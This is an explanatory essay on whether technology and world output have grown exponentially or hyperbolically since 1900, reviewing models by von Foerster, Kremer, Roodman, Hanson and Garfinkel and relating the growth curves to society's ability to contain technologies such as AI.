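# Exponential or explosive: how technology has grown over the last century, and what the answer means for containing it

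## What separates exponential growth from explosive growth?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. It grows explosively, or super-exponentially, when that percentage keeps rising. The two can look alike for decades, and writers on technology often treat the words as synonyms. But they lead to very different futures, because an exponential process doubles at fixed intervals, while each doubling of an explosive one takes less time than the last. Economists and AI researchers still disagree about which kind of growth technology has followed since about 1900.

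Their disagreement matters for containment. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) uses this term for society's power to restrain a technology or shut it down, whether it is still in development or already in public use. Containment ranges from monitoring and steering a technology already in use to preventing its spread altogether. Laws and safety tests take time to put in place, and the shape of the growth curve determines how far a technology advances in the meantime.

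### One equation for several kinds of growth

Let y stand for the size of whatever is growing, for example the world's yearly output. A single equation covers most of the cases that matter:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount that y gains per year. On the right, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B sets the shape. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate g, the proportional gain per year:

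g = s·y^B

When B is 0, y^B equals 1, so the growth rate is s at every size and growth is exponential. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by s, so an economy that grows at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years for as long as the rate holds.

When B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size, producing hyperbolic growth. At B = 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. At B = 0.5, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 41%. When B is below 0, the growth rate falls as the quantity gets larger. At B = −1, for instance, y gains the same absolute amount each year, which is linear growth, and the growth rate halves each time y doubles.

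Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes an interpretation of B from a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. If two separate populations each grow at 2% a year, their sum also grows at 2%, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. A positive B means that the combined population grows faster than its parts would on their own, which requires its members to affect one another, for instance by copying each other's inventions. A negative B fits a population whose members hinder each other, for instance by competing for limited resources.

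### The time left to a singularity

Hyperbolic growth has a strange property: the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. Finding the date takes one step of calculus. The time needed for each small gain dy is dy divided by the current speed, s·y^(1+B). Adding up all of these times, from today's size to infinity, gives 1/(B·s·y^B), with y at today's size. Since s·y^B is today's growth rate, the result simplifies:

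years left = 1/(B·g)

Turned around, the same formula gives the growth rate at any date:

g = 1/(B × years left)

The quantity is therefore proportional to the number of years left raised to the power −1/B, so it grows without limit as that number approaches zero.

Under explosive growth, infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the previous one by a constant factor, 2^B. With B = 1, a first doubling of 40 years would be followed by doublings of 20, 10 and 5 years, and the whole infinite series would add up to 80 years. An exponential also passes every bound eventually, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes the economist Robert Solow, who thought it quite another matter to predict that a quantity would exceed "any stated bound before Christmas."

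Hardly anyone who works with these models expects the infinity to happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats a singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that some factor the model neglects must take over before that date. Roodman suggests that this factor could be the time innovations take to spread, since a finite number of finite steps can produce very large numbers but never an infinite one. A hyperbola can still be a good model over a long stretch of history, just as an exponential can describe the early spread of a virus that will eventually run out of people to infect.

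Explosive growth can also occur without a singularity. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the quantity is finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth is therefore only one kind of explosive growth, and a rising growth rate does not by itself show that a curve will reach infinity by a particular date.

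### A worked example from 1900

Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year in 1900 and B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world output over the last 12,000 years. The singularity is then 1/(0.55 × 0.02), or about 91 years, away, in 1991. In 1950, 41 years remain, so the growth rate should be 1/(0.55 × 41), or about 4.4%. It would pass 30% around 1985.

The table sets that economy beside others that also start at 2% but have a smaller B.

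| B | Growth rate in 1950 | Growth rate in 2000 | Output in 2000 (1900 = 1) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4 | never |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 9.3 | 2400 |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 21 | 2067 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | none | none | 1991 |

A historian with a century of data could easily rule out the last row. If growth was 2% in 1900, any B of 0.5 or more would have sent output to infinity by 2000. This conclusion depends little on the exact starting rate. If growth in 1900 was 1.5%, a B of 0.55 moves the singularity to 2021 but still implies growth of more than 8% in 2000.

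The row for B = 0.1 is much harder to rule out. Its first three doublings take about 33, 31 and 29 years, against a steady 35 for the exponential. On a logarithmic plot, the curve would be about 6% below a straight line between its 1900 and 2000 values in the middle of the century. Ordinary economic shocks are larger than that. The Great Depression pushed output much further from its trend, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes it as the only real exception to the steady American trend. A century of data can therefore rule out strong acceleration but not weak acceleration.

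The reason is that the growth rate changes slowly when it is low. Under the equation above, g rises by B·g² a year. For B = 0.1 and growth of 2%, that is 0.004 percentage points a year, far less than the revisions statisticians routinely make to their figures. Weak acceleration becomes visible only over many centuries, or in something that already grows fast.

### How the curves look on a logarithmic plot

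On an ordinary graph, exponential and hyperbolic curves both run along the floor and then shoot upwards. It is tempting to look for the moment of take-off, but the location of the bend depends on the scale of the axes. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, demonstrates this by magnifying the part of a hyperbola where the take-off seems to occur: at the larger scale, the sudden turn becomes a gradual curve. (Nielsen goes on to reject any theory that divides economic history into stages with different causes, which is a much larger claim than the geometry can support.)

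A logarithmic plot makes exponential growth easier to distinguish from hyperbolic growth. Its vertical axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100, and the slope of the curve is the growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line. Linear growth rises quickly and then flattens, because a fixed yearly gain is an ever smaller share of the total. Hyperbolic growth bends upwards and becomes vertical at the singularity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) treat an upward bend on this kind of plot as the mark of super-exponential growth.

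Another important shape is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which the equation above does not cover because the curve has a ceiling. Its growth rate is k·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. On a logarithmic plot, the S-curve starts out straight and then flattens as it nears K. The growth rate is still 99% of k at 1% of the ceiling and 90% of k at 10%, so the early data alone would look exponential.

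Hyperbolas are also hard to distinguish from exponentials early on. If three economies were all growing at 2% in 1900, one along an exponential, one along a hyperbola with B = 0.55, and one along an S-curve with a ceiling fifty times the 1900 level, then in 1910 they would be growing at 2.0%, 2.2% and just under 2.0%. An ordinary recession would swamp these differences, even though the hyperbola is due to reach infinity within a lifetime and the S-curve will eventually stop growing.

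More precise measurement would help in choosing between particular curves, but no finite run of data can show whether a process has a singularity without an assumption about which family of curves it follows. Ord points out that whether it has one depends on its behaviour at every larger size it might reach. Growth can speed up or slow down beyond the range that has been measured.

For example, the research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human, and fits an exponential to its recent results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same results and forecasts a plateau soon. The paper acknowledges that its model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, which makes a good fit easier to get. Six months later, Ord still described growth in this measure as exponential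 or perhaps faster, so the plateau had not become obvious. Since both curves can fit the same results, a good fit alone is weak evidence for either.

### Two meanings of "explosive"

The word "explosive" causes trouble because some researchers use it for a shape and others for a speed.

Davidson defines explosive growth by its speed, as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. His shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), notes that this is about ten times the recent pace and would double the world economy every two to three years. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses the same threshold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year,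 so that a quick recovery from a crash doesn't qualify on its own.

Other researchers use "explosive" to describe the shape of the growth curve. *Modes of Growth in Dynamic Systems* (Garrett, 2012) and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) both use it to mean super-exponential. Davidson has used the word in both senses, five years apart.

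*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses "explosive" more loosely. It describes exponential growth as slow at first and explosive later, on the grounds that each doubling adds as much as all of previous history. But that is true of the early doublings too, and only the size of the numbers changes as the growth continues.

The shape of a growth curve does not determine how fast the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a simple model in which technology stands still and companies invest in AI systems that do the work of human employees. If each system is cheap enough, the economy settles at a constant growth rate above the 30% threshold, so its curve is exponential. On their rough estimate of $15,000 for a system that replaces one worker, a savings rate of about 20% would be enough. By contrast, the economy with B = 0.1 in the table is explosive in shape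 from the beginning but would not reach 30% growth until about 2367.

It is clearer to use "explosive" only for the shape of the growth curve and "the 30% threshold" for the speed. Either the shape or the speed could make a technology hard to contain. Ord observes that if AI made its own development ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

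### What can stand in for technology

Applying this mathematics to technology requires a way to measure it. Economists generally use "technology" to mean a kind of knowledge. In Roodman's example, it is the know-how to make a smartphone, not the phone itself. Nobody can count know-how directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each of which leaves something out.

GWP has the longest record. Roodman prefers it to population because he considers economic output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. But GWP combines population, output per person in the richest countries, and catch-up growth in poorer countries that adopt methods already in use elsewhere. If population growth falls from 2% to 1% while output per person keeps growing at 2%, GWP growth drops from about 4% to about 3%, with no change in the pace of technology. GWP also depends on what statistical offices record. Erdil and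 Besiroglu specify that the offices must include new products and collect data often enough, since figures that omitted new goods would understate growth in a rapidly changing economy.

A frontier economy is a country at the highest existing level of technology and income, and the United States is the usual example. Measuring output per person there excludes growth that comes from a rising population or from catching up with more advanced countries. Output per person still rises for reasons other than new ideas, for instance when workers get more machines, spend longer in school or work more hours.

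Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to remove those contributions too. Economists estimate how much of a rise in output comes from additional labour and capital, and attribute the rest to TFP. Roodman quotes the economist Paul Romer's example of iron oxide, which was once useful only as a pigment but which manufacturers later put on plastic tape to make video cassettes. The raw material was the same, but the instructions for using it had improved. TFP is the usual proxy for such improvements, but because it is a remainder, it also includes everything economists failed to measure, including errors in the value of capital and factories left half idle in a recession.

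Machine performance is a much more direct measure of engineering progress. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Such series are often precise, but each covers only one kind of device and doesn't measure what the improvement is worth or what it cost. Roodman notes that keeping Moore's law going has become more expensive.

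Whether growth looks linear, exponential or explosive can depend on the units used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which tracks the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. The choice of units can even produce an apparent singularity. If a machine's reliability climbs to 100%, its average time between failures goes to infinity, although nothing impossible has happened.

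Counts of inventions, whether patents or historians' lists of important discoveries, measure inventive activity more directly. But a simple count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transistor and leaves out whatever companies keep secret. Changes in patent law can also shift the numbers even if invention hasn't changed. A yearly count measures how many inventions are added to the total that year, rather than the total itself. If inventors produce the same number of equally important inventions each year, the total grows only linearly. For the total to grow exponentially, the yearly number must grow exponentially too.

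Adoption data record how many people or firms use a technology and how long it took to reach them. In one respect they are the most relevant data for containment, since a technology's effects on society depend on its use. But they measure the spread of knowledge rather than its growth. Because no technology can reach more than 100% of its possible users, every adoption curve must eventually level off, however fast technology as a whole is advancing. Comparing technologies can still reveal acceleration, if newer ones reach the same share of users faster than older ones did.

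## What is the evidence that growth was hyperbolic before the twentieth century?

The evidence for hyperbolic growth comes from a few very long series of world population and output. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and better farming mostly raised the population rather than incomes. Economists therefore treat the ancient population figures as a rough record of technology.

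### The early fits

The hyperbolic equation goes back to a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over 2,000 years by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the data. Roodman suspects that they first chose the date of the singularity, more or less informally. Once the date is fixed, they only need to fit a straight line, because the logarithm of a hyperbola is linear in the logarithm of the years left. They chose Friday 13 November 2026, and Roodman takes the choice of day as a sign that they were joking. As of October 2026, that date is five weeks away, and population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s.

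The economist Michael Kremer ran a more direct test in 1993. Using population estimates going back a million years, he compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start, rather than fitting a curve against time. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should rise with population. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas. Roodman reports that Kremer's regression on data up to 1960 gave a B of 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11, so the true value should lie between about 1.0 and 1.4 if the model is right. At 1.22, doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3.

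In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette extended the exercise to world output and stock prices. Their best-known estimate, a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, does not come from a simple hyperbola. When they fitted a plain power law to population from year 0 to 1998, the singularity fell in about 2078. They then added a wave whose peaks get closer together as the singularity approaches, each gap about 2.8 times shorter than the last. This raised the number of adjustable parameters from four to seven. The best fit gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079.

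The range of ten years comes from repeating the fit on eight versions of the population data, with a few points added or removed at either end. All but the version that stopped in 1970 gave similar dates. The range therefore shows how far the date moves when a few points change, not whether the wave belongs in the equation. A fit to the Dow Jones index since 1790 also gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette consider this agreement remarkable, but it is much less impressive because they had discarded most of the candidate fits for having parameters that looked implausible, partly by comparison with earlier stock market crashes.

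### Why Roodman added randomness

Roodman wanted a model in which history could have gone differently. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with a gross world product of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, calculated as 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Most of the early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's estimates before 1500 cover only the years 1 and 1000, so Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population.

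In a hyperbolic process, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds it up. An ordinary regression misses these lasting effects because it adds a separate error to each observation. The uneven spacing of the data makes this worse. The first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine, and Roodman shows that if Kremer's type of regression holds over five-year steps, it cannot also hold exactly over ten-year steps. Roodman also hoped that building randomness into the model would make the singularity possible rather than inevitable.

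The model works in continuous time. Over each tiny interval, the growth rate is roughly

g = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

The first term is the hyperbolic one. The second, δ, is a constant rate of gain or loss, and it would be negative if people steadily forgot useful knowledge. Roodman chose the size of the shocks for mathematical convenience, so that x = y^(−B) follows a random process that financial economists already use and whose probabilities they can calculate exactly. When x falls to zero, y reaches infinity.

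This allowed him to estimate B by maximum likelihood. For any values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks, he could calculate the probability of each observation given the one before it. He then searched for the values that made the whole series most probable, giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of the newest. He tested the method on simulated histories with a known B. The estimates were centred on the true value, and their spread was less than half that of Kremer's method.

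For the real series, this method gave a B of 0.55, the value used in the earlier worked example, with a standard error of 0.05. Roodman then calculated when output would become infinite if it continued from its 2019 level under the same model. Half of the possible paths do so by 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median year is 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, so randomness did not remove the singularity. But that probability assumes the model's structure is right, and the chance that the structure is wrong is vastly larger.

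The date also doesn't account for recent growth, because the model's growth rate is calculated from the size of the economy. With B = 0.55 and 28 years left before the singularity, a hyperbola should have been growing at about 6.5% in 2019. Actual GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of about 3.7% a year. Had Roodman started from 3.7% instead, the singularity would have fallen in about 2068.

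### How well the model fits

B stays positive under every check Roodman tried, although its size varies. Including three prehistoric observations, or using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950, gives values between 0.43 and 0.63. Scaling the ancient figures up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7 gives 0.62 or 0.49. When he ended the series in 2000 and switched to output estimates by another economic historian, Brad De Long, B fell from 0.60 to 0.52 and the median predicted year of the explosion moved from 2031 to 2022, when no explosion occurred.

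The choice of method matters more. When Roodman applied his model to population alone, his estimate of B was about half that from Kremer's regression, and the median singularity date moved to 2175. The model fitted income per person badly. With the values that best matched the figures for the world, or for France, which he used to represent the frontier economy, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE. This is a problem for using the GWP result as evidence about technology, because income per person is the closer proxy for technology in modern times. The good fit for GWP depends heavily on the long period when output mostly reflected the number of people.

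The model also does poorly on prehistory. Fitted to data from a million years ago onwards, it gives a 98% chance that the economy would never have taken off. Perhaps humanity was very lucky, but Roodman also suggests that the same parameters may not hold before and after the evolution of language.

His most useful test measures how unexpected the industrial revolution was under the model. For 1820, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated many possible histories from there, and compared them with actual output. At $741 billion, actual output was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the procedure for other dates, each time fitting the model to all earlier observations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the previous surge.

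If the model were correct, the values at the 14 dates Roodman tested should be spread evenly across the percentiles, in no particular order. A run of three values above the 90th percentile would occur among them only about 1% of the time. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Recent values, by contrast, are lower than the model predicts. A hyperbola can therefore pass close to nearly every point in the series and still miss how growth accelerated.

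### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a different shape in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He described the world economy as several economies growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. A new, faster-growing one barely affects the total at first because it is so small. Suppose an economy doubles every 900 years and contains a sector a thousandth of its size that doubles every 60 years. The small sector overtakes the rest after about 640 years, and total growth eventually climbs from under 0.1% a year to more than 1%, although neither part changes its own growth rate.

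Hanson used De Long's output series, with newer estimates of prehistoric population, to assemble 54 observations spanning two million years. A sum of four exponentials fitted them with an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The exponentials' better fit is not decisive, because they have eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has three.

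He preferred a version with three modes and an extra parameter for how abruptly each gives way to the next.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last date looks odd because factories had spread widely by 1900. In this version, the transition from farming to industry is very gradual because the two support each other. Better farming frees workers for industry, and industry supplies farms with better tools. Farming replaced hunting much more suddenly, since both needed the same land and labour.

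The farming and industrial economies each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before. Hanson calculates that if another mode arrives and the jump is similar, the world economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. His preferred version gives a much vaguer date for the transition, anywhere between 1976 and 2120, depending on which earlier mode he takes as a guide and how he measures its length. In one illustration, the first signs appear in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

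Hanson infers a great deal from two transitions, or three counting the earlier growth of animal brains, as he does. His own checks give mixed results. Using only data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version, which produces the forecast of doubling within weeks, predicted only a 22-fold increase. It also implies that world growth would reach about 5.5% a year by 2020, when the industrial mode was due to become the larger part, but actual growth was well below that.

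Roodman objects that the modes have little theory behind them. Taken literally, the equation requires the beginnings of every later revolution to have existed two million years ago, growing slowly until they were large enough to measure. It also makes growth depend on the date rather than on the state of the economy. Hanson's partial answer is that a new mode may become possible only when the economy is large enough, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. But then a larger economy is more likely to accelerate, which is the central idea of the hyperbolic model, except that growth speeds up in jumps rather than smoothly.

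For forecasting, the difference mainly concerns growth between jumps. AI Impacts notes in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* that growth under the current mode might be slower than a continuous curve implies, but a new and much faster mode could still come later. Even a sequence of exponentials can lead to a singularity. If each mode were faster than the last by a similar factor, and the economy grew by a similar amount during each, the modes would shorten as the doubling times of a hyperbola do.

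### How much the ancient data can show

Agreement between these fits is weak confirmation that growth was hyperbolic, because they share much of the same data. Kremer, De Long, Hanson and Roodman all rely on the McEvedy and Jones atlas for population after 10,000 BCE. Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than about 30%, but Roodman explains that this is partly because scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures.

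Some of the output data also depend on a theory of growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's series rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make B about 1. But De Long had calculated ancient income per person from the rate of population growth, using a relationship observed after 1800. His method shows income per person rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates show it falling slightly, from $467 to $453.

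Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that such data cannot support a smooth hyperbola. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for the years between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. If the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size raised to the power B, this claim means that B is 1, while exponential growth means that B is 0. His regression on population up to 1700 gave a confidence interval for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's result but includes exponential growth.

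The ancient evidence is fragile because changing one uncertain population estimate can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. Johansen and Sornette put world population at about 300 million 2,000 years ago and say that it took a little over 1,600 years to double. On these figures, population also doubled about every 1,600 years before year 1, so growth did not accelerate between the beginning of farming and the seventeenth century. If the population in year 1 was 200 million instead, growth accelerated substantially, with a doubling time of about 1,800 years before that date and 1,000 years after it. That is a change of one third, and the database from which Roodman takes his margins of error gives 75% either way for that year.

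Garfinkel also thinks that growth came in episodes. Archaeologists roughly estimate a region's past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains found there. These records often show a burst of growth within a single millennium, which they typically link to the arrival of intensive farming. Garfinkel sees the industrial revolution similarly, as a transition lasting a few centuries. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy and had almost no organised research, so he finds it easy to believe that they could not grow as fast as industrial ones.

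In an exchange below Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that figures too poor to show a smooth curve are also too poor to show steps, and that the idea of separate revolutions comes from the same uncertain history. Random growth produces bursts, he said, and anyone looking at a graph of it will find places to draw dividing lines. He added that a model with three separate exponentials needs more parameters than a hyperbola and still fits the period after 1500 badly.

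Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Potatoes and maize also arrived from the Americas at the start of the period after 1500, an unusual event that may have caused much of the population growth that followed. By the end of the exchange he considered the two accounts at least comparably plausible, and he saw about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon evidence could not help to choose between them. This position is more modest than the one in his post, which found very little support for the hyperbolic hypothesis.

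### Whether B is above 0

Roodman thought that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Kremer had found a B of 1, but any B above 0 is enough for a singularity, so rejecting 1 does not settle whether growth was hyperbolic. Garfinkel's interval includes 0, but it also extends almost to Roodman's 0.55. Data up to 1700 are too sparse and uncertain to distinguish an exponential from a moderately strong hyperbola.

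Roodman's other reply was that any curve will match any data if its supporters can attribute every gap to error. To compare curves fairly, one has to say in advance how the errors should behave, for instance that a high value in one period does not make another high value more likely in the next. One can then usually detect a wrong curve because it stays above or below the data for a long time. Neither Garfinkel's one-off transition nor Hanson's sum of exponentials included such a specification. Hanson mentions that his largest errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, the sort of pattern such a test would penalise.

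The demand is reasonable, but Roodman's model doesn't fully meet it either. The three high values in 1820, 1870 and 1913 are the kind of run that should not occur under the model. It has therefore partly failed a test that nobody has applied to its rivals. An explicit error model also cannot repair poor data. When Roodman scaled the ancient figures up or down, he moved them all in the same direction, so the check shows little about what would happen if one century's estimate were too high and the next too low.

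Still, no plausible error in the data could remove the acceleration over the whole period. World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million, but only 123 years, from 1804 to 1927, to double from 1 billion. Had it doubled every 123 years since 10,000 BCE, the 4 million people alive then would have become more than 10^30 by year 1, after more than 80 doublings, so growth must have been far slower for most of history. The evidence cannot show whether growth sped up gradually over thousands of years or mostly in a few centuries around the industrial revolution. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, calls the record "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit", even though the blog's wider argument relied on the accelerating pattern.

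If growth had followed a hyperbola for 12,000 years, the steady growth of the twentieth century would be a sharp break that needs a special explanation, and it would be natural to expect a return to acceleration. If the industrial revolution was instead a single transition from a slow growth rate to a fast one, we would expect steady growth afterwards.

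## Did world population and output change course after 1950?

World population and output both changed course after 1950. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since more than halved. Output growth jumped after 1950 to its highest rate on record, fell in the 1970s, and has shown no clear upward trend since. Neither is growing hyperbolically today, but researchers disagree about when each stopped.

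### Population against von Foerster's curve

*The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) uses a simplified version of von Foerster's equation, in which world population, in millions, is 215,000 divided by the number of years left until 2027. B is 1 on this curve, so the growth rate is 1 divided by the years left. The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates.

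| Decade | Actual growth per year | Growth on the curve | Actual population at the end | Population on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.9% | 1.4% | 3.0 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 1960s | 2.1% | 1.6% | 3.7 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.4 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 1980s | 1.8% | 2.4% | 5.3 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 1990s | 1.5% | 3.2% | 6.2 billion | 8.0 billion |
| 2000s | 1.3% | 4.7% | 7.0 billion | 12.6 billion |
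| 2010s | 1.2% | 9.3% | 7.9 billion | 30.7 billion |

For the first two decades, population grew even faster than von Foerster's hyperbola predicted. In a retrospective essay covered by Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall points out that the curve was more accurate than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. The actual and predicted growth rates met in the 1970s, then quickly diverged as the actual rate fell and the predicted rate kept rising.

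Sources differ on the year population growth peaked. Roodman dates the peak to 1968, at 2.1%, while Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates it to 1963 using UN data. Growth stayed close to 2% for most of the decade, so a small revision to the figures can move the peak by several years. Either way, it came within a decade of von Foerster's paper. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

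By the early 2000s growth had slowed to about 1.2% a year, and in the year to October 2025 it was 0.8%, or 69 million people, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). The UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) put the population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and growth at 0.83% for the year. At that rate there will be about 8.33 billion people on 13 November 2026, the day von Foerster's curve reaches infinity.

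Von Foerster's original equation divides 179 billion by the number of years left before the singularity, raised to the power 0.99. The population it predicts passed 8.33 billion in 2004 and is now, five weeks before the singularity date, about 1.7 trillion. He and his co-authors allowed for an error of five years either way, but even a singularity in late 2031 would imply about 36 billion people today.

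The original equation also explains a disagreement about when the forecast failed. Korotayev sees population leaving the hyperbola in the early 1970s, whereas SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the failure to around 1993. Von Foerster's curve was about 7% below the actual population in 1960, and the gap widened over the following decade. The curve therefore didn't catch up until the early 1990s, although population growth had been slowing for a generation by then. Korotayev's curve starts higher, so the slowdown shows up sooner. The growth rate, which peaked in the 1960s, is a better guide to the change than the date when the curve and the actual population cross.

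Von Foerster and his co-authors thought the outcome could be avoided. They wanted people to halve the world's birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily.

### Output growth since 1950

Growth in world output did not slow in step with population growth. The next table uses Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars, and Roodman's finding that output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The last column shows the average growth on a smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, the median date in Roodman's model.

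| Period | Actual growth per year | Output added per year | Growth on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | $40 billion | 1.2% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | $70 billion | 1.6% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | $460 billion | 2.2% |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | $770 billion | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | $1,900 billion | 5.1% |

World output grew 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, more than twice the rate on the hyperbola. Growth then fell to about the hyperbola's rate for a quarter of a century. It has been clearly slower only since 2000, and the gap has been widening as the hyperbola's growth rate rises, reaching about 6.5% in 2019.

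This comparison leaves out the random shocks in Roodman's model. With those shocks, two slow decades could be bad luck, and the hyperbola might still describe the long-run tendency. Roodman's own test, which found nineteenth-century output surprisingly high, includes these shocks. In that test, all four observations since 1990 were low in the predicted range. Each simulation started from actual output at the previous date, so one bad decade would not automatically make the next result low. Roodman concludes that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

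That is reasonably strong evidence that the model doesn't describe the last few decades, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Roodman says the slowdown could be permanent or a century-long pause, and that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

Slower population growth accounts for more than half of the fall in world output growth from 1950–1973 to 2000–2019. Population growth fell from about 1.9% a year to about 1.2%. Growth in output per person also slowed, from about 2.9% a year to about 2.4%, and it averaged only about 1.4% between 1973 and 2000.

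### Why the proposed break dates differ

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) dates the break in world output to about 1955. The world economy was then growing faster than ever before, but Nielsen's curve was rising faster still. The curve is a hyperbola with B fixed at 1, and the best fit to Maddison's figures from the year 1000 to 1955 reaches infinity in 1972. Its growth rate is 4.5% in 1950, almost 6% in 1955, more than 8% in 1960 and 14% in 1965. An economy growing at a steady 5% would have fallen below this curve in the mid-1950s without slowing down.

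Korotayev dates the break in both population and output to 1973. His curve for output has a B of 0.5 and reaches infinity in 2005. Between 1950 and 1973, growth on this curve averages 4.8% a year, almost exactly the actual rate, so the break appears only when the post-war boom ends. For 1990, the curve implies growth of about 13%, around four times the actual rate.

Some writers prefer a date of about 1960, based on plots of the world economy's doubling time on logarithmic axes. Doubling times fall for thousands of years on these plots and then level off. How sharp that change looks depends on the end date chosen for the plot, because a logarithmic scale has no zero and the horizontal axis has to show years before some end date. If that date is 2020, the 40 years from 1960 to 2000 take up as much of the axis as the 120 years before them. If it is 2100, those 40 years take up less than a third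 as much space as they did with 2020, and the levelling off is far less noticeable.

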